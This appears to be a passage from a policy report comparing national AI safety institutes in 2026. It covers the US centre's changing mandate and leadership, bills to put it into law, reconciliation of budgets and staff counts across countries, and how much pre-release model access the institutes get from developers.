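The American change of mission was sharper in tone. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), dated 3 June, Lutnick complained that others had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. Under the accompanying task list, the centre would still test for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and would also assess foreign competition and oppose foreign regulation. The list omitted deepfake detection, which the Centre for Future Generations had found among the institute's research topics in 2024.

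The centre's own priorities changed more than the list did. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) gave the centre five focus areas. The first was to support AI adoption throughout the American economy, and another was to encourage the adoption of American AI abroad. The official mandate includes no general duty to promote AI adoption at home, so someone who read only the mandate would miss the first focus area.

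#### The June 2026 order

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), President Trump's order of 2 June, gave other agencies a job very close to the centre's. Trump told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Trump also told the three agencies to design a voluntary scheme for developers to show such models to the government early. He specified that nothing in that part of the order authorised compulsory licensing.

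The order does not name the centre. The commerce secretary, acting through NIST, is only one of several officials whom the lead agencies must consult. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington consultancy BGR, found that the requirement to consult the secretary was itself added to the May draft.

The two mandates can formally coexist because the centre leads unclassified evaluations and the new process is classified, but how they fit together in practice is harder to establish. In October, Reuters described the centre as having a role in the administration's framework for testing models before deployment. That role must come from later arrangements or from the requirement to consult NIST, and either would be easier to change than a task written into the order.

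#### Directors and the White House

The centre also had three heads within four months. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former researcher at the AI company Anthropic, four days after Burns took charge. According to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July article on the AI policy news site Transformer, people attributed the removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Chris Fall took over and resigned in July, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported and the Commerce Department confirmed. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then also became the centre's acting head. In early November the centre still had no permanent director.

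It was also becoming unclear who the staff answered to. Under the plan reported by Reuters, three senior officials would move and report to White House science adviser Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross. A Commerce official cited in the report said the plan began about six months earlier, when Lutnick invited the two men to help manage the centre.

On 8 November the Associated Press reported a less formal arrangement, in a story that ABC News ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former government officials, speaking anonymously, told the agency that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. The two stories broadly agree, but neither establishes that the centre has a new legal host. On 24 November the centre was still seeking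 comments on draft guidance as part of NIST, in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "NIST" is therefore still the right entry for the host in December 2026, with a note about the reported arrangement.

Some critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise the centre's findings or soften them to benefit the industry. Others thought closer ties to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. The British experience partly supports the second view. Transformer noted that the UK institute also has no regulatory powers but seems to have more influence across government, and that its chief technology officer also advised the prime minister. But that arrangement was stable and publicly known. An informal reporting line that the public learns of from anonymous officials offers much less protection if a test result is unwelcome.

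#### Bills to put the centre into law

Lutnick set the centre's present mandate by press release, and a successor could undo it the same way. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, tried to change that with the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), which he introduced in the U.S. House with four co-sponsors on 18 June. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously a week later, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

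The draft text from the U.S. House of Representatives, dated two days before the bill's introduction, would mostly turn the centre's existing tasks into duties. The commerce secretary would have to maintain a centre within NIST and appoint a director. The director would evaluate American and foreign models, support voluntary standards and make voluntary agreements with developers. The main additions are these:

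- The centre could run classified evaluations as well as unclassified ones.
- Its director would take part in any White House process on AI policy between agencies, and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council.
- It would have to publish its standards and guidelines, after consulting AI developers, but could choose whether to publish its evaluations.
- It could exchange staff and information with similar institutes abroad, except those in countries that US law treats as adversaries.

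The second of these would give the director an official route to the White House. Everyone would know about that route, which makes it better than the informal one the Associated Press described.

Under the draft, the centre would have no regulatory or enforcement powers, and the section creating it would expire after five years. No government in the United States could use information that a company gave the centre to regulate the related activity. In the European design, by contrast, the office that examines a model can use what it finds to enforce the law. The American approach should make companies more willing to share information voluntarily, but also make it harder to act on what they share.

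The main disagreement in committee was over money, and Obernolte withdrew an amendment to raise the authorisation from $20 million to $100 million a year. Members did adopt one new task. According to the House Science Committee, Representative Whitesides, a California Democrat, added an assessment of trends in autonomous AI research and development, meaning AI systems that do AI research themselves. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that neither this bill nor any of the other AI bills approved in committee that summer had reached the House floor by 17 September.

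The Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published as a discussion draft in June, would change more. It too would write the centre into law and have it develop standards and voluntary guidance, with a director chosen by the commerce secretary, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). The centre would also license private auditors, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire one of these auditors to check whether they were meeting the bill's transparency requirements.

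Transformer added that the centre would leave NIST but stay in the Commerce Department, and that developers would not have to follow their auditors' recommendations. Companies would still be legally required to have an auditor approved by the centre. In the table, the AI Security and Innovation Act would change the American legal basis from a ministerial decision to a statute and leave the six functions unchanged. The Great American AI Act would be the first of these changes to add an entry to the enforcement column. By July it looked unlikely to pass, because most Democrats objected to how far it would override state laws.

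### Two common errors

Institutes with the same name can have very different mandates. From June 2025 until autumn 2026, the US centre and the Canadian AI Safety Institute were both called "CAISI". The American CAISI had to lead evaluations of models and had no role in giving grants, while the Canadian one had to support research, much of it through CIFAR. Counting published model tests would therefore make Canada seem to be doing very little, as counting grants would for the United States, but neither count would measure how well the two bodies did their jobs.

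Renaming can also make one institute look like several. Scale AI's partnership with the US centre began in February 2025, when the centre was still the AI Safety Institute, and produced the DualChem test in October 2026, after the centre had been renamed twice, according to FedScoop. The AI Security and Innovation Act would add a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House draft gives this name inconsistently, with "Security" in the main text but "Standards" in its entry for the table of contents.

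The other error is to compare what one institute is supposed to do with what another has done. For example, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the US centre to study Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points and to publish evaluations "as appropriate". A reader who mistook this instruction for a description of the centre's work would credit the centre with research that no other institute has in its mandate.

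But in August 2026 Representative Ro Khanna complained, in a letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), that the centre had reportedly stopped including such findings in its published evaluations of Chinese models. The letter is from an opposition politician and relies on press reports. It is also unclear from the letter whether the centre stopped the research or only stopped publishing it, and the words "as appropriate" allowed the administration to do either. The task is part of the centre's mandate, but it should not count as work done in 2026 without some evidence that the centre did it.

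Transformer found a similar gap between the centre's mandate and its influence. The mandate makes the centre the industry's main government contact for testing. But when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, the centre seems to have tested Mythos only days before Anthropic took it offline, and the results apparently had little effect on the decision.

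The remedy is to keep two entries for each function, one for what the mandate assigns and one for the latest dated evidence of the institute doing it. For testing, the US centre would have "required" in the first entry and its July 2026 joint assessment with the UK institute in the second. The second entry sometimes includes work that is hard to predict from the first. For example, NIST lists an agreement under which the centre helps the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, evaluate AI before departments buy it. The mandate covers this only under a general duty to coordinate with other agencies, but it may be one of the more useful functions for a government to copy when deciding what a new institute should do.

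## Putting budgets and staff numbers on one basis

In July 2026, Transformer put the UK institute's budget at almost six times the US centre's. In November, an Associated Press story on ABC News put it at about eight times. Both ratios are defensible, because the journalists counted different American money and probably different British money as well. Anyone comparing two institutes' budgets first has to find out what each figure includes.

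### From announcement to spending

A budget figure may be the amount a minister has announced, a legislature has authorised or appropriated, or an institute has spent. These amounts can differ a great deal, and newspapers tend to call all of them "funding".

The American stages are the easiest to tell apart because Congress authorises and appropriates money in separate decisions. Roll Call reported that Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the US centre in fiscal year 2026, which ran from October 2025 to September 2026, so the centre may have received less. The AI Security and Innovation Act, the bill to write the centre into law, would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, or $120 million in total, but the centre would receive only what Congress then appropriated.

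British figures usually start with a spending review, in which the Treasury sets departments' budgets for several years at once. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, the June 2025 review gave the UK institute £240 million as part of £2 billion for the government's AI plan. That October, DSIT (2025) put the institute's budget at £66 million for 2025/26, then £60 million a year until 2029/30. The £240 million is the total for the four years at £60 million, so the annual budget fell by 9%. With inflation at 2% a year, the last £60 million would buy about 6% less than the first.

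DSIT described the money as enough to maintain the institute's current operations. It also warned that spending might differ from its plans, because it intended to move money between years and away from programmes that underspent or did badly.

Actual spending is harder to find. In its annual report for 2025–26, DSIT divided its total of £15.5 billion into broad lines, such as £2.5 billion for science and research and £269 million for "capability". The institute, with about 0.4% of the department's money, does not have its own line. The report repeats the £240 million figure, but that is a plan for later years. The best British figure is therefore still a planned budget, and a written question in Parliament may be the quickest way to learn what the institute spent.

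The institute's move to the Cabinet Office in July 2026 will make the next set of accounts harder to read. Computer Weekly reported that month that peers were asking what would happen to science and technology funding while the government set up a new department for business, science and trade. Lionel Tarassenko, an independent, wanted an assurance that the institute would keep up its momentum, and the minister, Ruth Anderson, replied by pointing to the role of the new AI minister. Any figure for 2026/27 should be listed with the department that supplied it, because the other department may have paid for part of the year.

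Sums that cover several years also need their first and last years stated. Canada's C$50 million over five years averages C$10 million a year. Australia's annual figure is less certain because the period covered by its A$29.9 million is not established. Australian governments usually present new spending over four years, which would make it about A$7.5 million a year, but anyone using that figure should label it an assumption.

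Even annual figures do not cover the same twelve months. The British and Canadian financial years start in April, the Australian one in July and the American federal one in October. The difference rarely matters when budgets are stable, but it affects the comparison between the UK and the US, as shown below.

### What the money pays for

Two institutes with equal budgets may have very different amounts left for their own work if one of them gives grants to other researchers. The AI Security Institute lists more than £15 million in grants on its website, without saying over how many years. It says it can "mobilize" this money, so some of it may come from partners. The most cautious assumption is that the whole £15 million comes out of a single year's £60 million, which would leave £45 million, or about $60 million, for everything else. The US centre has no mandate to give grants, so the British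 institute would then have six times as much money for in-house work, compared with eight times as much in total. The grants probably narrow the gap by less than this.

Budget totals should include grants when comparing how much governments spend on AI safety research, but not when comparing how many models their institutes can afford to test. This choice could matter more for Canada, because of its CIFAR grants, than for Britain.

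Published budgets can understate an institute's resources, because the ministry or agency that hosts it often pays for its offices, lawyers, recruiters, security vetting and computer systems. The US centre may not even pay its acting head, who is also the director of NIST. None of the published figures shows how much of this support an institute receives. DSIT listed only research and development budgets, so the British figure of £60 million leaves out any of the institute's administrative costs that the department paid from another budget.

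If the US centre left NIST and became independent, it would have to buy services that NIST now provides, and part of any budget increase would be spent on those services. The AI Security and Innovation Act calls for a study of moving the centre out of NIST, according to Transformer.

Computing power can distort the totals far more than office costs can. The AI Security Institute advertises priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of publicly funded computing. That is 25 times its annual budget, but many other researchers use the same machines. A fair estimate would multiply the hours the institute used by the price an outside customer would pay. Without a published record of those hours, the computing belongs in a separate note outside the budget total.

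Companies also contribute services in kind. The October 2026 package for AI included a new biosecurity laboratory, separate from the institute, that OpenAI and Anthropic will support. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) put OpenAI's contribution at £100 million in computing and credits for using its models. Anthropic's is worth up to £100 million and includes technical support. EconoTimes pointed out that this support is not cash. The laboratory can't use the credits to pay salaries or buy another company's services, and credits valued at normal customer prices may cost the company much less to provide. Any similar help an institute receives should be left out of its budget for the same reasons.

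### Exchange rates and purchasing power

The British conversions below use the rate of £0.7472 to the dollar (about $1.34 to the pound) given in Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (24 October 2026). At that rate, £60 million is $80.3 million. At the 2024 CSIS study's rate of $1.30 to the pound, it would be $78 million. The difference is about 3%, so the exchange rate explains almost none of the disagreement over the British and American budgets.

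Market exchange rates can still mislead when prices differ greatly between countries. Economists therefore convert at purchasing power parity, the rate at which a given sum buys the same basket of goods in each country. Wages and rents are much lower in India than in the US, so this conversion would make an Indian institute's budget look several times larger than it does at market rates.

Purchasing power parity is reasonable for converting administrators' salaries and rent. It works badly for specialised chips and computing time, which cost about the same everywhere, and for leading AI researchers, who can often choose between employers in several countries. These are large costs for any institute that tests frontier models, so the market exchange rate, averaged over the budget year, is the better default. If the two methods rank two countries differently, both results are worth reporting.

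### Counting staff

The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, according to its website. It also has policy, operations and strategy teams, but does not list their size. Comparing this figure with another institute's total staff would overstate the other institute's relative size.

Transformer reported in July that the UK institute had more than three times as many staff as the US centre, but did not specify which employees it counted. The US centre had around 30 technical staff if the ratio covered only them, but if it covered all employees, the US number could be considerably higher, because the UK total is unknown. The US centre has lost staff since it began, and ABC News mentioned departures in November, so the July ratio may be out of date.

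Employment arrangements also make budgets and staff numbers harder to compare. Someone on secondment works at the institute, but another body may still pay their salary. Contractors appear in the institute's spending but often not in its headcount. Most people who work for France's INESIA are probably employed by its member organisations.

Some people, including the UK institute's chief technology officer and the US centre's acting head, hold two jobs. A headcount includes each of them as one full member of staff. Counting full-time equivalents, where two half-time workers count as one, avoids this if the institute records how people divide their time.

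The most useful figure would be the number of full-time-equivalent technical staff on a given date, including secondees and contractors, with a second figure for all other staff. The date matters because published information can be out of date. The British institute's web page still names Adam Beaumont as interim director, although two other people were signing letters as its directors by November 2026. Transformer dates Beaumont's appointment to September 2025, so the page seems to describe the institute as it was in the 2025/26 financial year, which would also explain why it gives a budget of £66 million.

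More money will not always mean more specialists. The AI Security and Innovation Act would limit how many "critical technical experts" the US centre could hire. Roll Call reported that Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, proposed an amendment to remove the limit but withdrew it, acknowledging that the right number was not yet clear.

### The latest figure for each institute

In the table below, "not established" means that there is no confirmed current figure for the institute alone, not that the institute has no money.

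| Body | Amount | Period | What the amount counts | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £60 million a year | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | Planned research and development budget, before the £120 million of October 2026 | More than 100 technical staff |
| United States | Up to $10 million | Fiscal 2026 | Appropriation; leaves out a $10 million loan | Less than a third of the UK institute's |
| Canada | C$50 million | Five years, from the 2024 budget | Announced money, probably including grants to outside researchers | Not established |
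| Singapore | S$10 million a year | Not established | Reported funding for an institute inside an older university centre | Not established |
| Australia | A$29.9 million | Not established | Announced money for a new institute | Not established |
| Japan | Not established | – | Costs fall within the Information-technology Promotion Agency | Not established |
| South Korea | Not established | – | Costs fall within a state research institute | Not established |
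| India | Not established | – | Costs fall within the IndiaAI Mission | Not established |
| France | Probably no separate budget | – | Member organisations contribute people and facilities | Not established |
| European Union | Not established | – | Costs fall within the European Commission | About 50 in the safety unit, a 2024 estimate |

Only the British and American amounts have both a firm period and a clear budgetary status. The Canadian and Australian amounts are announced figures. Singapore's S$10 million a year is widely reported but would need checking against the accounts of the university centre or its funders. CSIS estimated in 2024 that most institutes had about $10 million a year, but that estimate is too old and too general to fill the gaps for individual countries.

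France's INESIA is the clearest case of an institute whose budget may be impossible to compare, because it is not a legal entity and has no obvious accounts. Adding up its members' budgets would be much worse than leaving the budget cell empty, because the French cyber-security agency and a national computer science institute do a great deal of work unrelated to testing AI models.

The same mistake is easy to make with India, because the IndiaAI Mission covers much more than safety. The budget of the EU's whole AI Office would include the cost of enforcing the law, so its safety unit is the better match for other institutes. The unit's staff also contribute to enforcement, however.

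### Where "six times" and "eight times" come from

Transformer's figure for the American centre is $15 million a year. It consists of $10 million from appropriations and half of a $10 million loan that covers two years. The loan came from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology. ABC News gave the centre's allocation as $10 million a year and left out the loan.

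Neither article states its British figure, but it is fairly easy to guess. At the October exchange rate, £66 million is $88.3 million, or 5.9 times $15 million, which fits "almost six times". Using £60 million gives only 5.4 times. For £60 million to give 5.9, the pound would have had to be worth about $1.47 in July, well above the October rate.

The November ratio fits the lower British figure. Dividing $80.3 million by $10 million gives 8.0, whereas £66 million would give 8.8, closer to nine. The July comparison therefore seems to have used the British budget for 2025/26, and the November one the budget for 2026/27. The British lead appears to grow between the articles only because the second leaves out the loan. The lower British budget alone would have reduced the ratio, so the two articles do not show that the gap widened.

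The American and British fiscal years also start six months apart. American fiscal year 2026 covers the last six months of Britain's 2025/26 and the first six of its 2026/27. Taking half of each British budget gives £63 million, or $84.3 million, for the same twelve months.

| British budget | Against $10 million | Against $15 million |
|---|---|---|
| £60 million (2026/27) | 8.0 | 5.4 |
| £63 million (matched to US fiscal 2026) | 8.4 | 5.6 |
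| £66 million (2025/26) | 8.8 | 5.9 |

The US centre could spend $15 million in 2026 including the loan, but the loan is temporary, so $10 million is the better measure of what Congress gives it each year. If the centre has to repay the loan from later budgets, counting it as income now would also mean subtracting the repayments later. The UK institute's budget was between 5.6 and 8.4 times the US centre's in fiscal 2026, depending on whether the loan is counted.

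The American figure for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, is less certain. ABC News was still citing $10 million a year in November. That may be right, but it is not a confirmed appropriation for 2027.

### The £120 million and the American proposals

On 24 October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the UK institute to spend on testing, research and technical standards. Four days later, *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026), a City AM article, listed "£120m for the AI Security Institute". Because that wording omits "additional", someone who read only the article could mistake the sum for the institute's whole budget or assume that it replaced the existing £60 million a year.

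The HM Treasury announcement and the press reports give the amount without dates, so the number of years it covers is not established. EconoTimes reported that another item in the package, £23 million for research on AI and the economy, covers three years, but the institute's funding may cover a different period. Three years is a reasonable guess, because the institute's existing plan has three full financial years left to run after 2026/27. The detailed Budget tables or a ministerial answer should give the period.

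Until then, the next table shows how much the period changes the result. It adds the £120 million to the existing £60 million a year, assuming equal annual payments, and compares the total with four American budgets. The $10 million and $15 million columns use the fiscal 2026 amounts. The $20 million and $100 million columns assume that Congress appropriates the full amounts the proposals would authorise.

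| Years covered by the £120 million | UK total per year | Against $10m | Against $15m | Against $20m | Against $100m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the new money | £60m ($80m) | 8.0 | 5.4 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Four | £90m ($120m) | 12.0 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 1.2 |
| Three | £100m ($134m) | 13.4 | 8.9 | 6.7 | 1.3 |
| Two | £120m ($161m) | 16.1 | 10.7 | 8.0 | 1.6 |
| One | £180m ($241m) | 24.1 | 16.1 | 12.0 | 2.4 |

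If the money lasts three years, the British budget will be about thirteen times the American appropriation. If Congress doubled the appropriation to $20 million, the ratio would fall to just under seven, but the gap would still be wider than the one Transformer reported in July.

The proposed $100 million, about £75 million, would put the American centre's budget above the UK institute's old budget of £60 million. It would exceed the institute's new budget only if the British government spread the £120 million over more than eight years, adding less than £15 million a year.

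The figure appears in the draft Great American AI Act, according to Transformer, and in the amendment that Obernolte withdrew. Roll Call reported that Obernolte offered the amendment in committee, but sources told Transformer that a procedural rule had stopped such amendments before anyone formally introduced them. The rule prevents new bills from exceeding the House Appropriations Committee's ceiling, which was $20 million for the centre.

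Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" for all the work the bill would give the centre, but also told the committee that nobody could yet know how much it needed. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, also supported a higher figure. In these accounts of the debate, neither the $20 million nor the $100 million came with a published costing, so the larger figure reflects ambition more than an estimate of what testing costs.

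Koopman also lists £40 million in the British package for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI agents operating outside their intended controls. This is a separate item and should not be added to the institute's £120 million unless the government puts the unit inside the institute. The two sums are easy to combine by mistake because the institute was already helping to plan for such incidents, and doing so would raise its apparent budget to £160 million.

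The headline totals also differ. Reuters reported about £600 million for the package announced on 24 October, and Koopman reported more than £700 million after further measures on Budget day. EconoTimes added up the items in the first announcement and reached £621 million, a total the government had not published. Only about a fifth of that £621 million is for the institute.

### Dividing by population, GDP and staff

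Critics of small budgets often divide them by a country's population or its gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything its economy produces in a year. Five countries have figures that allow a rough calculation. The table below uses rounded populations and approximate annual GDPs for the UK (69 million people, $4 trillion), the US (340 million, $30 trillion), Canada (41 million, $2.3 trillion), Singapore (6 million, $0.6 trillion) and Australia (28 million, $1.8 trillion).

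The table converts Canadian and Australian dollars at an assumed rate of about 70 US cents and Singapore dollars at about 78. The Australian figure is based on the assumption that the A$29.9 million covers four years. The British figure leaves out the £120 million.

| Country | Annual budget, US$ | Per person | Per $1 million of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 80 million | $1.16 | $20 |
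| United States | 10 million | $0.03 | $0.33 |
| Singapore | 7.8 million | $1.30 | $13 |
| Canada | 7 million | $0.17 | $3.0 |
| Australia | 5.2 million | $0.19 | $2.9 |

The United States falls from second place to last on both measures, and including its loan would not change that. Singapore moves from third to first per person, but its lead over the UK is too small to mean much and would disappear if even a modest part of the new British money were counted. Canada and Australia swap places depending on the measure, but the gaps between them are smaller than the likely exchange-rate errors.

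The number of years Australia's funding is assumed to cover affects the ranking much more than any choice of exchange rate. If the A$29.9 million covered only one year, Australia's annual budget would be about $21 million, second on the list and ahead of the United States.

On these figures, the United States would still rank last both per person and as a share of GDP with a budget of $20 million. At $100 million, it would spend about 29 cents per person and $3.30 per $1 million of GDP, more than Canada and Australia on both measures but still far less than the UK and Singapore.

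The total budget, rather than either of these measures, is the right number for comparing what institutes are able to do. Testing whether a model can help someone make a weapon takes about the same work in Singapore as in the United States, so the larger country does not need fifty times as many testers. Dividing by GDP is better for judging effort, such as whether a rich country is contributing its share to work that benefits everyone.

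The difference between the UK and US budgets looks less important than the difference between either budget and the spending of a single company under examination. Reuters noted that Anthropic alone had more than $12 billion in operating expenses in the previous year. The UK institute's planned annual budget is less than 0.7% of that, and the US centre's appropriation is less than 0.1%. These percentages don't show how much a government needs to spend, because an evaluator does not have to build the model.

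Budget per staff member can be compared only for the UK and US institutes. The UK institute's budget was 5.6 to 8.4 times as large as the US institute's in fiscal 2026. The UK institute also had more than three times as many staff, so its budget per staff member was at most about 1.9 to 2.8 times as large.

The British institute's budget pays for grants, which the American centre does not give, and may have to cover services that NIST provides to the centre without charge. The British institute may also spend more on computing. The difference in budget per employee therefore does not show that the British institute is wasteful or pays its staff twice as much. Comparing what each government spends per tester would require both institutes to publish the salaries and computing costs of their testing teams, excluding grants and including an estimate of what their hosts provide.

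## Comparing access to AI models

An institute can have plenty of money and skilled testers and still see a new model only when the public does. The UK institute came close to this in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with it. Comparing budgets and staff would not have shown this change, so access needs its own entry, although there is less evidence on it because developers and governments publish few details of their agreements.

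### A scale of access

"Access" can mean anything from a paid account to a copy of the model. The scale below applies to closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model).

| Level | Name | What the institute can do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Public use | Use the product that any customer can use |
| 1 | Early access | Test a finished model, with its safeguards on, before release |
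| 2 | Safeguards off | Test a version that has weaker safeguards or none |
| 3 | Inside information | Also see internal documents, private tools or details of how the safeguards work |
| 4 | Weights | Hold a copy of the model and run it on its own machines |

Testers with public access see what an ordinary customer would get, but a refusal may hide an ability that a determined attacker could still reach. Testing with the safeguards off measures that ability directly. If the developer explains how a safeguard works, testers don't have to guess before they try to break it. An institute that held the model's weights could retrain the model, study its internal workings and test it without the developer watching. It would also become a target for thieves, so a sensible institute might not want the weights.

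Institutes can skip levels of access. For example, a regulator may have extensive documentation on a model that its staff have never run, and the record should show the missing level.

Besides the level of access, a comparison should record how long before release the institute gets the model, which developers take part, and whether the law requires access or developers grant it voluntarily. Timing matters because a developer has little time to fix a flaw that testers find the day before release. The list of developers matters because an agreement with one company gives no access to its rivals' models. Each entry also needs a date, because access can change much faster than a budget.

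### The British agreements

The UK government has voluntary written agreements with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Google made the firmest promise, agreeing in DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) to give the institute "priority technical access" to its frontier models. The agreement lasts 36 months, until about the end of 2028. The two sides did not define "priority" or set a minimum period of access before release. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but Google LLC of California signed the agreement.

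The AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind made a separate research agreement after two years of joint work, including model testing. According to the institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, the two teams will share data and ideas and publish together. One topic Google DeepMind (2025) listed is how to monitor a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before answering. This cooperation is valuable, but it does not guarantee the institute early access to Google's next model.

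The OpenAI agreement is looser. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* says only that the parties' work "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with the institute. The technology news site DIGIT reported that Anthropic's memorandum also involves the institute, and that the company hoped its assistant, Claude, would be used in British public services.

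Google's memorandum likewise mentions a version of its Gemini model for government departments. The parties stated that taking part would not help or harm Google in competing for government contracts. But when one document covers both safety testing and possible sales, each side has a commercial reason to keep the relationship friendly. Araujo and colleagues noted a similar worry in 2024, that institutes might go easy on companies whose goodwill they need.

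The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* gives better evidence of how deep the access goes. Anthropic and OpenAI gave the UK institute's testers private tools and details of their safeguards, which puts the institute at "inside information" for those two companies. None of these documents mentions handing over the weights of a closed model.

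System cards, the reports that developers publish about their models, are a useful check because they come from the company, not the institute. Transformer found that the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable credit the UK institute with finding vulnerabilities. An institute that a card doesn't mention may still have had access, since its findings may be classified or the developer may have chosen to omit them.

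### The American agreements

The US centre has published agreements with more developers. The first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The centre added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. It had also renegotiated the older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, and a spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called them "ongoing".

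NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other agencies can take part. This puts CAISI at "safeguards off", one level below the UK institute, but the gap may not be real, because NIST was announcing new agreements while the UK institute was describing finished work, and they had reason to mention different things. Anthropic and OpenAI also wrote about their work with the two institutes together.

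NIST also reported that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. The number of pre-release tests could be much lower than 40, because NIST's description of the work also covers assessments after release and other research.

Later in May, the Commerce Department removed the section of its website about the agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. It gave no explanation, according to Transformer. In the August letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, Representative Ro Khanna asked the commerce secretary to justify the removal. Removing a web page does not cancel an agreement, and Transformer's sources said in July that the centre was testing frontier models as before. But the department's website would have shown less evidence of access in June than in early May, even if the testing had not changed. Anyone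 recording access should save a dated copy of each agreement or announcement.

Evidence of the centre's tests also became scarcer. In June, officials told the centre to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the president's new order on AI, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The centre and the UK institute still published a joint assessment of a Chinese model in July. If the US tested closed models but published nothing about them, outsiders would have little way to tell whether it tested many or none.

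### The 30-day review

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 lets developers volunteer their most capable models for government review for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", a group that the government helps to choose. The press often described this period as the 30 days before a model's wider release, but if the partners get the model some weeks before the public does, the government's access can begin well over a month before public release.

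An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days for early access. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that Trump rejected that draft over fears that it would slow innovation, and that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, dropped his opposition once the period was shortened. The order's text provides only for early access and does not specify whether developers should switch off safeguards or hand over internal documents.

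This access also belongs to the federal government as a whole. The order does not guarantee the US centre a place in the review, and unnamed sources told the Journal that some officials believed the order gave a new group work that the centre already did. A comparison should therefore list the review separately from the centre's own agreements.

Much of the rest of the US framework is secret. In August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that, according to a White House official, the government had finished the framework by its deadline. The White House had no plans to publish it (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that there is no public definition of the models covered and no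 public criteria for choosing trusted partners. Nobody outside the process can tell whether a foreign institute could qualify as a trusted partner.

It is also debatable how voluntary the review is. The Brennan Center concluded that developers could apparently release a model over the government's objections, but might face legal and financial retaliation. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In July, CNBC reported that the government would have to approve the partners who received certain Anthropic and OpenAI models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* reported that a White House official denied that the government approved releases and called participation voluntary. "Voluntary in law" is probably the safest entry for the American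 review, since "goodwill" suggests a freer choice than these companies seem to have had.

### How Britain lost access and regained it

The September request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, gives the fullest account, based on reports by Politico and Bloomberg. The White House wanted to test new models and secure American systems before developers shared the models with partners. A senior official gave a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies". Anthropic did not give the UK institute its Mythos 5.1 model, which it had released only to a group of American organisations. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

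On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request. Developers could again share models with the UK institute before release, according to a Reuters summary in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The change did not require them to do so.

Politico reported that the original request was for British testers to wait until the Americans had finished, while the Telegraph reported that it was for developers not to share models with the British at all before release. Under Politico's version, the UK institute might still have had some access before release, though perhaps only for a few days. This is one reason to record how long early access lasts, not just whether it exists.

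Google's memorandum is not legally binding, so it would not have protected the institute if the White House had made a similar request to Google.

### The EU and the other institutes

The EU's AI Office is the only one of these bodies with a clear legal right to information from developers. Under the AI Act, a company must tell the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the current threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations in training, or of learning that it will. The company must also keep technical documents about the model and supply them on request. If the documents are not enough, the office can demand access to the model itself, through the interface that software developers use or by other technical means, including the source code.

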